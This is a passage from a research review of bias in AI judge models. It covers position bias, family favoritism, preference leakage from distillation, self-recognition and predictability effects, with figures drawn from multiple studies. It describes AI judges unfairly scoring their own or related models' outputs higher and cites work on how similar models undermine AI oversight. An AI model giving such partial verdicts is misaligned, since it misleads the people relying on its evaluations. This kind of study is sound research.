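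The possibility is a serious one because several of the judges were very sensitive to presentation order. Swapping the order reversed the Gemma judge's verdict on 78.8% of pairs, Yi's on 53.4%, Llama's on 47.3% and Qwen's on 42.1%. Inconsistency about the content alone could not produce more than 50%. If a judge independently picks the text it prefers with probability $p$ each time, it reverses its verdict with probability

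$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 32% when $p$ is 0.8 and peaks at 50% when $p$ is 0.5. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first text with probability $q$ reverses its verdict with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Under this model, Gemma's rate corresponds to choosing the first text 88% of the time.

The researchers counted every reversed pair as a tie, which stops position from favoring any family. But this discards any real favoritism in those pairs, so the measured lift is too small. It also pulls the judge's averages toward 0.5, which can make a judge from a weak family appear to favor its siblings.

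Among pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points, about three times the main figure. This is evidence that indiscriminate judging did not produce the whole effect. But the researchers don't treat 21.1 as a corrected estimate, because selecting consistent pairs changes the mix of judges. The Qwen judge contributes many more of these pairs than the Gemma judge.

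Other checks suggest the size of the effect is less certain than the narrow interval implies. Removing the Qwen judge lowers the overall lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge leaves it between 7.1 and 9.1. The researchers also reran part of the test with the smaller model from each family as the judge and the models' weights at higher precision. The overall lift was nearly the same, at 6.6 points, but it varied more between families. It was 11.5 points for Gemma and 8.3 for Yi, but only 3.7 for Qwen and 3.1 for Llama, both with intervals that reached zero. Qwen and Llama, the two families whose results cannot come from indiscriminate judging, thus had the least certain effects in this rerun. Across 72 variations of the analysis, the lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

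### The human check

Three researchers with graduate training in language technology also labeled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. Before measuring any favoritism, the study excluded one researcher for agreeing poorly with the other two and giving nearly the same confidence rating every time. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 had results from all four judges.

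For this check, the study used a logistic regression, which estimates how much a factor changes the odds that a judge supports a text. Across all the data, a shared family raised the odds by 31% (a coefficient of 0.270). On the pairs with human labels, the coefficient was 0.370 when the regression left out the labels and 0.382 when it included them. If sibling judges had only been rewarding better answers, one might expect the coefficient to fall when the labels were included.

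The check is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study's design almost guarantees this outcome. Every answer had one sibling judge and three unrelated ones, so good answers had no more sibling judges than bad ones. This balance already keeps differences in quality from biasing the coefficient, so adding a measure of quality could hardly change it. The study's controls for answer length and overall family strength could hardly change it either.

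It is unclear whether a sibling judge's extra support goes to the right answers. Some of that support may be good judgment, because a Qwen judge might recognize merits in Qwen text that the other judges overlook. A stable coefficient can't rule this out. Researchers could use the human labels to test it by counting how often the two human labelers agreed with the sibling judge on pairs where it disagreed with the other judges.

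### Text that a judge finds easy to predict

One possible source of the lift is familiarity, because siblings' text was more predictable to the judges. Over the first 400 characters of each answer, the judges' average log-probability per token was −0.69 for siblings' text and −1.38 for unrelated models' text. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

Adding this predictability to the logistic regression reduced the coefficient for a shared family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, though it remained statistically significant. Predictability also strongly predicted a judge's support.

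The 61% drop does not measure how much of the favoritism familiarity causes, because adding a variable to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even when that variable is unrelated to the other variables. If siblings learned from the same examples, that training could also both make a text easy for the judge to predict and lead the judge to favor its content or style. Predictable text may sometimes be better, too. An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. A rougher measure of resemblance, which compared texts by overall meaning and style, did not predict support.

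Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference and found that it explains only part of it. They grouped answers by how predictable they were to each of nine open-weight judges. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the judges still wrongly passed their own failed code 1.48 times as often as failed code from unrelated models. On medical criteria, the ratio was only 1.03.

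### What one relative on a panel can change

A few points of win rate matter most when the competitors are close. In May 2026, the median gap between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that relies on a model judge, was 1.09 points. Only one of the nine gaps was larger than 6.7 points. The 6.7-point figure and the leaderboard gaps measure different things, so comparing them gives only a sense of scale.

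*Who Judges Matters* also compares the winners chosen by different panels with those chosen by all four judges together. When a panel included a relative of one competitor but not of the other, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the four-judge verdict.

Favoritism does not explain all of those changes, because replacing or removing a judge also removes its other preferences and errors. Dropping one family from the four-judge panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. The Qwen judge alone disagreed with the reference on 22.1% of comparisons. The Gemma judge alone disagreed on 58.3%, mostly because it tends to choose the first text. Balancing the families on a panel would reduce family favoritism, but it would not correct that tendency.

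### Newer models and rubric scoring

Pombal and colleagues, who tested more recent judges, also calculated their self-preference ratio for siblings. This is the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its siblings' failures, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. The table shows both ratios for seven of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Code: own failures | Code: siblings' failures | Medical: own failures | Medical: siblings' failures |
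|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Outside the GPT family, most judges treated their siblings' failures much as they treated their own. Family favoritism varied with the task as well as the judge. The Claude judges were lenient toward their own and their siblings' failures on code, but slightly strict toward both on medical answers. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions, most sibling ratios were close to 1.

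These ratios have the same weakness as a row score. They compare different writers under one judge, and some writers' failures are harder to spot. The researchers also had a committee of GPT-5 and four judges from other developers decide by majority vote. On code, the committee wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.18 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one vote, so at least two unrelated judges must have made each of these mistakes. GPT-5's failures are evidently hard for many judges to catch, which probably explains part of GPT-oss-120B's ratio of 8.95.

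The medical test, HealthBench, allows a column comparison. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, many of them subjective. It has no answer key, so the reference is a majority vote of five large judges from different families. For each judge and writer, the paper gives the difference between the judge's score and the reference on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for how strict the judge is overall.

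GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points above the reference. Its sibling GPT-oss-120B scored them 2.0 points below, and the ten judges from other families averaged 4.8 points below. GPT-5's score for itself was therefore 9.4 points higher than the average of those ten, and its sibling's was 2.8 points higher. But the ten varied widely, and both Claude judges gave GPT-5 higher scores than its sibling did. GPT-5 scored GPT-oss-120B only about half a point higher than the ten judges did.

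The evidence that Gemma judges favor their own family is weak, although Pombal and colleagues cite Gemma as a visible family effect. Unrelated judges overscored Gemma 3 4B by similar amounts. The two larger Gemma judges scored it 3.1 and 4.4 points above the reference, the two Llama judges 3.2 and 3.3, and the two smaller Qwen judges 4.1 and 4.9.

### A judge that was harsher on its relatives

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) includes a side check on family favoritism, with mixed results. Smaller Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models wrote feedback on short stories, and larger models from the same families compared pieces of that feedback in pairs. The Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.80 points higher than the average from the other two judges, and the Llama judge gave its own family one 2.63 points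 higher, but the Qwen judge gave its own family one 2.78 points lower.

The Qwen judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that showed a lift of 7.6 points on general prompts. The different task may explain the reversal. The Qwen models may instead have generally written the weakest feedback here. If so, and if the Qwen judge distinguished good feedback from bad more sharply than the other judges did, it would have given its own family a lower win rate without being biased against it. That would be the opposite of the problem with the Yi judge.

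Stahl and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these figures. Judges also disagreed about models from unrelated families. The Gemma judge gave Llama's feedback a win rate 5.07 points lower than the other judges did, a larger gap than any of the three family effects. Differences of two or three points in this study may therefore be ordinary disagreement between judges.

### Which judges these results cover

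All the judges in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier. The newest are GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models, and no judge was a Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi or Grok model. Ansari and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but measured how each one ranked its own answers. Their data could also be used to estimate family favoritism, because GPT-5.6 Sol and its sibling GPT-5.6 Terra ranked each other's answers to the same 620 clinical questions.

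## Favoritism inherited through training data

A judge can also favor a model that another company built, if that model learned from the judge's text. Suppose a startup has GPT-4o answer thousands of questions and then fine-tunes an open model from Mistral on the answers. The student picks up some of GPT-4o's habits of style and layout along with its knowledge. If GPT-4o later compares the student with a competitor, it may reward those habits as well as the quality of the answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect and made the main measurements of it in *Preference Leakage*.

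Their definition involves three models. A generator writes the training text, a student learns from it, and a judge scores the student. Preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the generator scores the student's answers higher than an equally competent but unrelated judge would. The generator and the judge can be related in three ways:

- Same model: one model writes the training text and judges the student.
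- Inheritance: one of the two descends from the other, either through its weights or through training on its output.
- Same family: the two are different models in one family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

### Measuring the leakage

Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They chose base models because an assistant version might already have been trained on output from another company's model. The three students built from each base model therefore differed only in their teacher. The teachers then judged the students in pairs on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

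Let $WR(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to student $i$, where student $i$ learned from judge $i$. The average of the two judges' win rates for that student is

$$AVG(i,j) = \frac{WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)}{2}$$

If a student wins 60% of its comparisons before its related judge and 40% before the other, the average is 50%. The related judge's figure is 10 points above that, a relative excess of 20%. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students in the pair:

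$$PLS(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i) - AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j) - AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval, for example, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The leakage score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4%.

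When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates, which here is 18.3 points. The same gap produces a higher score when one student is much stronger. If the weaker student's average win rate were 20%, the score would be about 29%.

Both judges saw the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't by itself create leakage. Poor judgment can't explain this example either, because it would only pull the win rates toward 50%, and these two judges preferred different students. But the score doesn't show which judge was biased, since one fair judge and one biased judge would also produce a positive result.

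The table gives the average score over the two tests. The researchers added the pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
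| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Among the three original pairs, leakage on Arena-Hard was statistically significant for both pairs that included Gemini, but not for GPT-4o and Llama. The exact size of the leakage depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Rewording them raised the leakage score for GPT-4o, Gemini and their Mistral students from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and lowered it from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval.

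A score near zero means the two judges gave the students nearly the same win rates. GPT-4o and Llama may both have judged fairly, or they may have shared a preference for the same student. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to these human choices, Gemini favored its students most and Llama least. The researchers suggest that a teacher with a distinctive style gives its students more to copy. The difference between the two judges also matters, because Llama and its students showed clear leakage when paired with Gemini but almost none when paired with GPT-4o or Claude.

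### Leakage through more distant relatives

In the experiments above, the teacher and the judge were the same model. The researchers also tested more distant relationships, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

To test inheritance, the researchers had the first student models write answers and trained new copies of Mistral-7B on those answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged these new models, which had not been trained directly on the judges' own text. To test family relationships, the researchers had other GPT and Gemini models judge the original students. They counted GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the same series as the teachers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as a different series.

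| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts as before | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Leakage hardly weakened over a second generation of training. The differences among the first three averages are probably not meaningful, since rewording the judge's instructions changed the same-model average by about as much, from 23.6% to 27.6%. On AlpacaEval, both kinds of inheritance produced more leakage than using the same model.

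The fall to 8.9% and then 2.8% fits the idea that more closely related models share more preferences. But the judges in the last row were also older and weaker. Two judges that could barely tell the answers apart would have a leakage score near zero however closely they were related to the teachers. Testing the effect of distance alone would require equally capable judges at each distance.

### What the student picks up

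Most of the leakage seems to come from copying the teacher's text. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers produced the 23.6% score. Li and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the better of two responses more likely and the worse one less likely. They first fine-tuned the students on human-written answers, then used the teachers only to choose between pairs of responses, and leakage fell to 5.2%. When they put four of the teacher's examples in the prompt without changing the student's weights, the score was −2.7%.

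In another experiment, the teacher's text made up 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the student's 30,000 training examples, and the rest came from people or from a mixture of other models. Leakage rose with the teacher's share, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

Smaller students generally showed more leakage. Scores for Llama 3 students rose from 23.4% at 8 billion parameters to 26.8% at 1 billion. But among Qwen2.5 students, the 3-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 35.4%, compared with 31.1% for the smallest. The researchers suspect that small models learn mostly the surface features that recur throughout the training text. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, which have definite answers and so depend less on taste, and higher on programming and writing.

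The judges did not seem to recognize their own students' answers. Shown one answer at a time, they identified it correctly 41% to 53% of the time. Shown two answers and asked which came from their student, they were right 30% to 52% of the time. But BERT, a small and much older language model, correctly sorted 82.4% of answers among the three students after training on labeled examples, compared with about a third expected from guessing.

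These results are compatible because the tasks were different. BERT was trained on thousands of answers labeled with their source and only had to tell the three groups apart. The judges had no examples and no record of which models had been trained on their output. So the text contains traces of the teacher that a judge can prefer but can't easily attribute. Self-recognition, which Mahbub and Feng link to self-preference, is therefore an unlikely explanation for leakage.

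To find out which traces matter, the researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove either their style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available.

| Version of the answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
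| Formatting removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Rewriting the answers to remove their style nearly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini, but reduced it by less than a quarter between Llama and Gemini. Some of the reduction may come from the rewriting itself, since passing every answer through one model makes the answers more alike. The remaining leakage could reflect a preference for content, or for traces of style that survived.

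### Corrections

The effect is hard to isolate on real leaderboards. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2.0, while people vote on LMArena. Three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. GPT-4 ranked one place higher. The two leaderboards differ in much more than their judges, and four models are too few to show that leakage caused these differences.

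Li and colleagues tested five corrections on answers that people had already compared. They measured error bias, which is the difference between two rates of error:

$$\text{Error bias} = P(\text{judge picks related answer} \mid \text{people preferred the other}) - P(\text{judge picks other answer} \mid \text{people preferred the related one})$$

Suppose people preferred the unrelated answer in 100 pairs and the judge wrongly chose the related one in 30 of them. If people preferred the related answer in another 100 pairs and the judge wrongly rejected it in 12, the error bias is 18 points. Unlike the leakage score, this measure checks the judge against human preferences, and a judge that makes random mistakes has an error bias of zero.

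Without any correction, the error bias was 17.8. Telling the judge to be impartial left it at 18.3, and paraphrasing the texts left it at 18.7. Having the judge reason step by step reduced it slightly, to 15.6. Estimating one overall bias and subtracting it everywhere raised the error bias to 20.7. The best method, contextual calibration, reduced it to 7.3 by estimating the bias separately for each kind of case from similar examples set aside in advance.

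This test may not have measured leakage. According to the paper's main text, each pair contained an answer from a GPT-4 student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. According to its appendix, the other answer came from GPT-4 itself. If so, the test measured self-preference, meaning GPT-4's preference for its own text over its student's. Contextual calibration also requires the evaluator to know which candidates are related to the judge.

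### A test with newer models

The judges in the main experiments date from 2024, and a small test with newer judges found no consistent leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 examples of feedback for dental hygiene students. They trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored 200 answers from each version on seven qualities, including correctness and safety.

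The team reasoned that if Claude favored models that had learned from Claude text, its scores for both students should rise relative to GPT's as the training set grew. None of the seven qualities showed this rise for both students. Of the 14 comparisons, three moved in the expected direction, six moved in the opposite direction and five showed no clear change. On correctness, Claude's scores rose from 0.059 to 0.168 above GPT's for the Qwen student but fell from 0.200 to 0.148 above GPT's for the Granite student.

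This design could easily have missed leakage. Every student trained entirely on Claude text, so the experiment varied the amount of that text but not its share of the training data. The smallest set may have been enough to pass on Claude's habits. In a different experiment, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could identify a student's teacher after only 32 training examples. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an outlier on several qualities, which makes it a poor standard of comparison. The result is weak evidence that newer judges are free of leakage, but it shows that a judge won't necessarily favor every model trained on its family's text.

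### Students that become judges

A student model may also adopt its teacher's preferences and apply them when judging other models. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues found signs of this in *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), before the work on preference leakage. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models on each other's answers to 52,000 prompts, then had them choose between answers from other models.

After training on Mixtral's text, Llama 2 7B chose answers from Mixtral-based models 2.3 percentage points more often and answers from Llama 2-based models 3.3 points less often. After training on Llama 2's text, Mixtral chose answers from Mixtral-based models 3.5 points less often and answers from Llama 2-based models 4.4 points more often. Training on another model's text also raised a judge's agreement with that model's verdicts by as much as 13.2%. A judge's base model still influenced its preferences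 more than the new training text did.

These shifts may partly reflect changes in how well the models judge answers. Llama 2 agreed with human choices 4.6 points more often after learning from Mixtral, the stronger model, while Mixtral agreed with them 9.9 points less often after learning from Llama 2. If the Mixtral-based answers were generally better, a more skilled judge would choose them more often and a less skilled judge would choose them less often, even if neither had inherited any favoritism.

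Developers also train small judge models directly on a large model's verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that such a judge inherits the large model's biases, including any preference for long answers or for the large model's own text. The guide recommends checking the judge against independent human ratings.

### Teachers that developers do not disclose

An evaluator who wants an unrelated judge therefore has to know which models' output the candidates and the judge were trained on. Developers often don't reveal this. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of covertly collecting Claude's output. More recently, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (October 2026) described reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

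The practice appears to extend well beyond these companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on American ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Some may not need to query those models at all, because they could buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct collection (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). If the allegations are true, choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to ensure that they are unrelated.

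Researchers can sometimes identify a student model's hidden teacher from the student's text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared word sequences were an unreliable clue, but that students reproduced their teachers' typical patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

The method from Rawat and colleagues compares a model with an earlier version of itself. For a text $y$ by a possible teacher, the score is

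$$f(y) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

Here $\ell$ is a model's average loss per token, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. $R$ is the earlier version and $S$ is the later one. If the loss on a teacher's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.9, that teacher scores 0.3. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher. The score uses the change in loss, not the later version's loss alone, because some models' text is easy for any model to predict.

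The method picked the right teacher for all 19 students that the researchers trained themselves, and for seven public models that learned from DeepSeek-R1. But it needs a suitable earlier version, and for reasoning models it also needs the teacher's full written reasoning. With only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, it failed to identify the teacher of any of the seven public models. This is a serious limitation, because many closed models show users only an answer or a summary of their reasoning. Establishing whether any candidate was the teacher is also harder than picking the most likely one. When the researchers set their detection threshold without examples from a given teacher, accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

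The method produced some suggestive results for models with an unknown history. Alibaba's QwQ-32B appeared closest to DeepSeek-R1, which came out between QwQ's preview and its final release. DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of OpenAI's o1 or of the QwQ preview. OpenAI's GPT-oss models appeared closest to DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview, but that result is very uncertain because there was no suitable earlier version to compare. Rawat and colleagues treat all three findings as preliminary. One member of the team works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

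*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains that models may agree because they independently reached the same conclusion, saw the same test questions in training, or inherited something from a shared source. Checking whether two judges agree is therefore not enough to tell which of these happened.

A hidden teacher can also make leakage harder to detect. Suppose a student trained on GPT text deserves to win half its comparisons with a rival, but a GPT judge gives it 60%. The evaluator checks this result with another company's judge, which gives the student 58%, but doesn't know that this judge also learned from GPT text. The two judges differ by only two points, so the leakage score is close to zero even though both have overrated the student. Human ratings would expose the error, as would an answer key for questions with definite answers.

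## Whether the favoritism follows kinship or resemblance

A student model trained on a judge's text is related to the judge and also writes like it, so preference leakage doesn't show whether kinship or resemblance causes the favoritism. The distinction affects how evaluators should choose judges. Using a judge from an unrelated lineage solves the problem if only kinship matters, but may not if resemblance does, because models with no known connection can still write alike or make the same mistakes.

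Researchers have proposed three explanations, which make different predictions about an unrelated model that writes like the judge and a sibling that doesn't.

| Explanation | Unrelated model that writes like the judge | Sibling that writes differently |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the judge identifies its own or a relative's text and favors it | Favored only if the judge mistakes it for a relative | Favored if the judge still identifies the family |
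| Predictability: the judge favors text whose next words it can easily predict | Favored | Not favored |
| Shared beliefs: the judge favors answers that match its own, including wrong ones | Favored only when it reaches the same answers | Favored when it reaches the same answers |

### Recognizing the author

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 2,000 news articles, half from the XSum collection and half from CNN and the Daily Mail. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models.

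The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using pairs of summaries from 500 articles. Both became more than 90% accurate, and their preference for their own summaries rose along with their accuracy. Across the fine-tuned versions, the relationship between the two scores was nearly linear. Training on one news collection also changed both scores on the other.

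As controls, the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These copies' self-recognition and self-preference scores fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning itself did not create the link, but another explanation is possible. A model trained to pick the longer of two summaries may keep doing so whatever it is asked. If its own summaries are longer, it will pick them both as its own and as better, so the two scores rise together although neither causes the other. Training for recognition could have the same effect, because both tests use the same kind of pairs and require the same answer, "1" or "2".

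Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence and say that proving the cause would require tools for examining models' internal workings that did not yet exist. They also had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, which Roytburg and colleagues added when they repeated the experiment. On both news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than they chose other models' losing summaries. Even if the other models' summaries were better, this suggests that the original self-preference had little to do with authorship.

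Roytburg's team also found that judges were about as uncertain when the losing answer was their own as when it came from another model. If judges favored their own text because they recognized it, one might expect them to vote for it more confidently.

Newer models did poorly when researchers asked them who had written a text. For *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) collected 100 short and 100 longer texts from each of ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When each model had to pick the author of every text from a list of the ten, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with those two families.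 On a simpler yes-or-no question about whether they had written a text themselves, the models averaged 82% on short texts and 72% on longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because comparing two texts is easier than identifying the author of one. Panickssery and colleagues also found much weaker recognition when models saw one text at a time, and GPT-4 rarely claimed to have written any of them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) says that whether models can recognize their own text is contested. A judge might also respond to familiar features of a text without being able to identify its author, but that would be closer to the predictability explanation.

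Judges treat a text differently when they are told who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, and then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Labeling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true. Without labels, judges scored their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06), excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found a related effect in word associations, where models preferred the name of whichever model they identified as.

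Recognition could cause favoritism, but these judges showed it only when given a label. The selections did contain clues to their source, since a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The lack of favoritism without labels also fits the predictability explanation, because every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so no model's wording could be more familiar. It is harder to reconcile with the shared-beliefs explanation, because each model had consistent preferences when choosing story elements but did not reward those preferences when scoring.

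### Predictable text

A text's perplexity measures how hard it is for a model to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always 25%, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

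Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judge models favor answers with low perplexity, meaning text that is more predictable to the judge. They took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and grouped them by difference in perplexity. They then compared how often judges and people chose each answer. Most of the open models they tested, including Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

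The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of six judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This supports predictability over recognition as the explanation for the favoritism. It is weaker evidence about kinship, because the other models included the judges' relatives. For example, Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B both judged and wrote answers.

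The test also left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because its perplexities were unavailable. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This difference may not be favoritism, because people preferred the other answer in only 12% of pairs. If people had chosen the worse answer in a random 10% of all pairs, most of their choices in that 12% would be mistakes, and a perfect judge would disagree with them on about 78% of those pairs, more than GPT-4 did.

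Later studies suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. In *Who Judges Matters*, accounting for predictability reduced the family coefficient by 61%. *Fairness or Fluency?*, which had judges compare answers in different languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, one judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

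None of these studies compared texts that were equally good but differed in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to make such pairs from very short stories by Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B. They used an unrelated base model, OLMo-2, to measure predictability, and tried three methods:

- They asked Zephyr for an improbable story. The results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories.
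- They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. A typical token became less than half as probable, but the stories got worse. In a blind reading of four pairs, the median coherence score was 3.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the ordinary stories.
- They selected ordinary stories that happened to be less predictable. The difference was small on average, and two of the four they read had serious breaks in logic.

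The researchers read eight pairs of stories and preferred the more predictable story in six of them. A judge that did the same might be right. Running a judge on these pairs would settle the question, but the researchers never did.

Their main experiment tested whether assistant training makes judges prefer predictable writing. They followed OLMo-2 and Zephyr from base model to assistant and had each family judge the other's stories. Training made the stories more predictable. Measured with an unrelated base model, average surprise per token fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. But when judges chose the better of two stories, training did not raise any judge's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point, according to the main estimates. With only ten story prompts, the data can't exclude an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed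 most.

This makes assistant training an unlikely source of a strong general preference for predictable stories, at least in these small models. A weaker preference could already exist in the base model. OLMo-2's base model favored the more predictable story by about two points in an average pair, though Zephyr's did not. No model judged stories from its own family, so the experiment doesn't test family favoritism.

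### Shared mistakes

A judge can also favor a model because the two believe the same things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of resemblance by comparing models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models often agree simply by being right. Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

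$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. For a set of questions $D$, it is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

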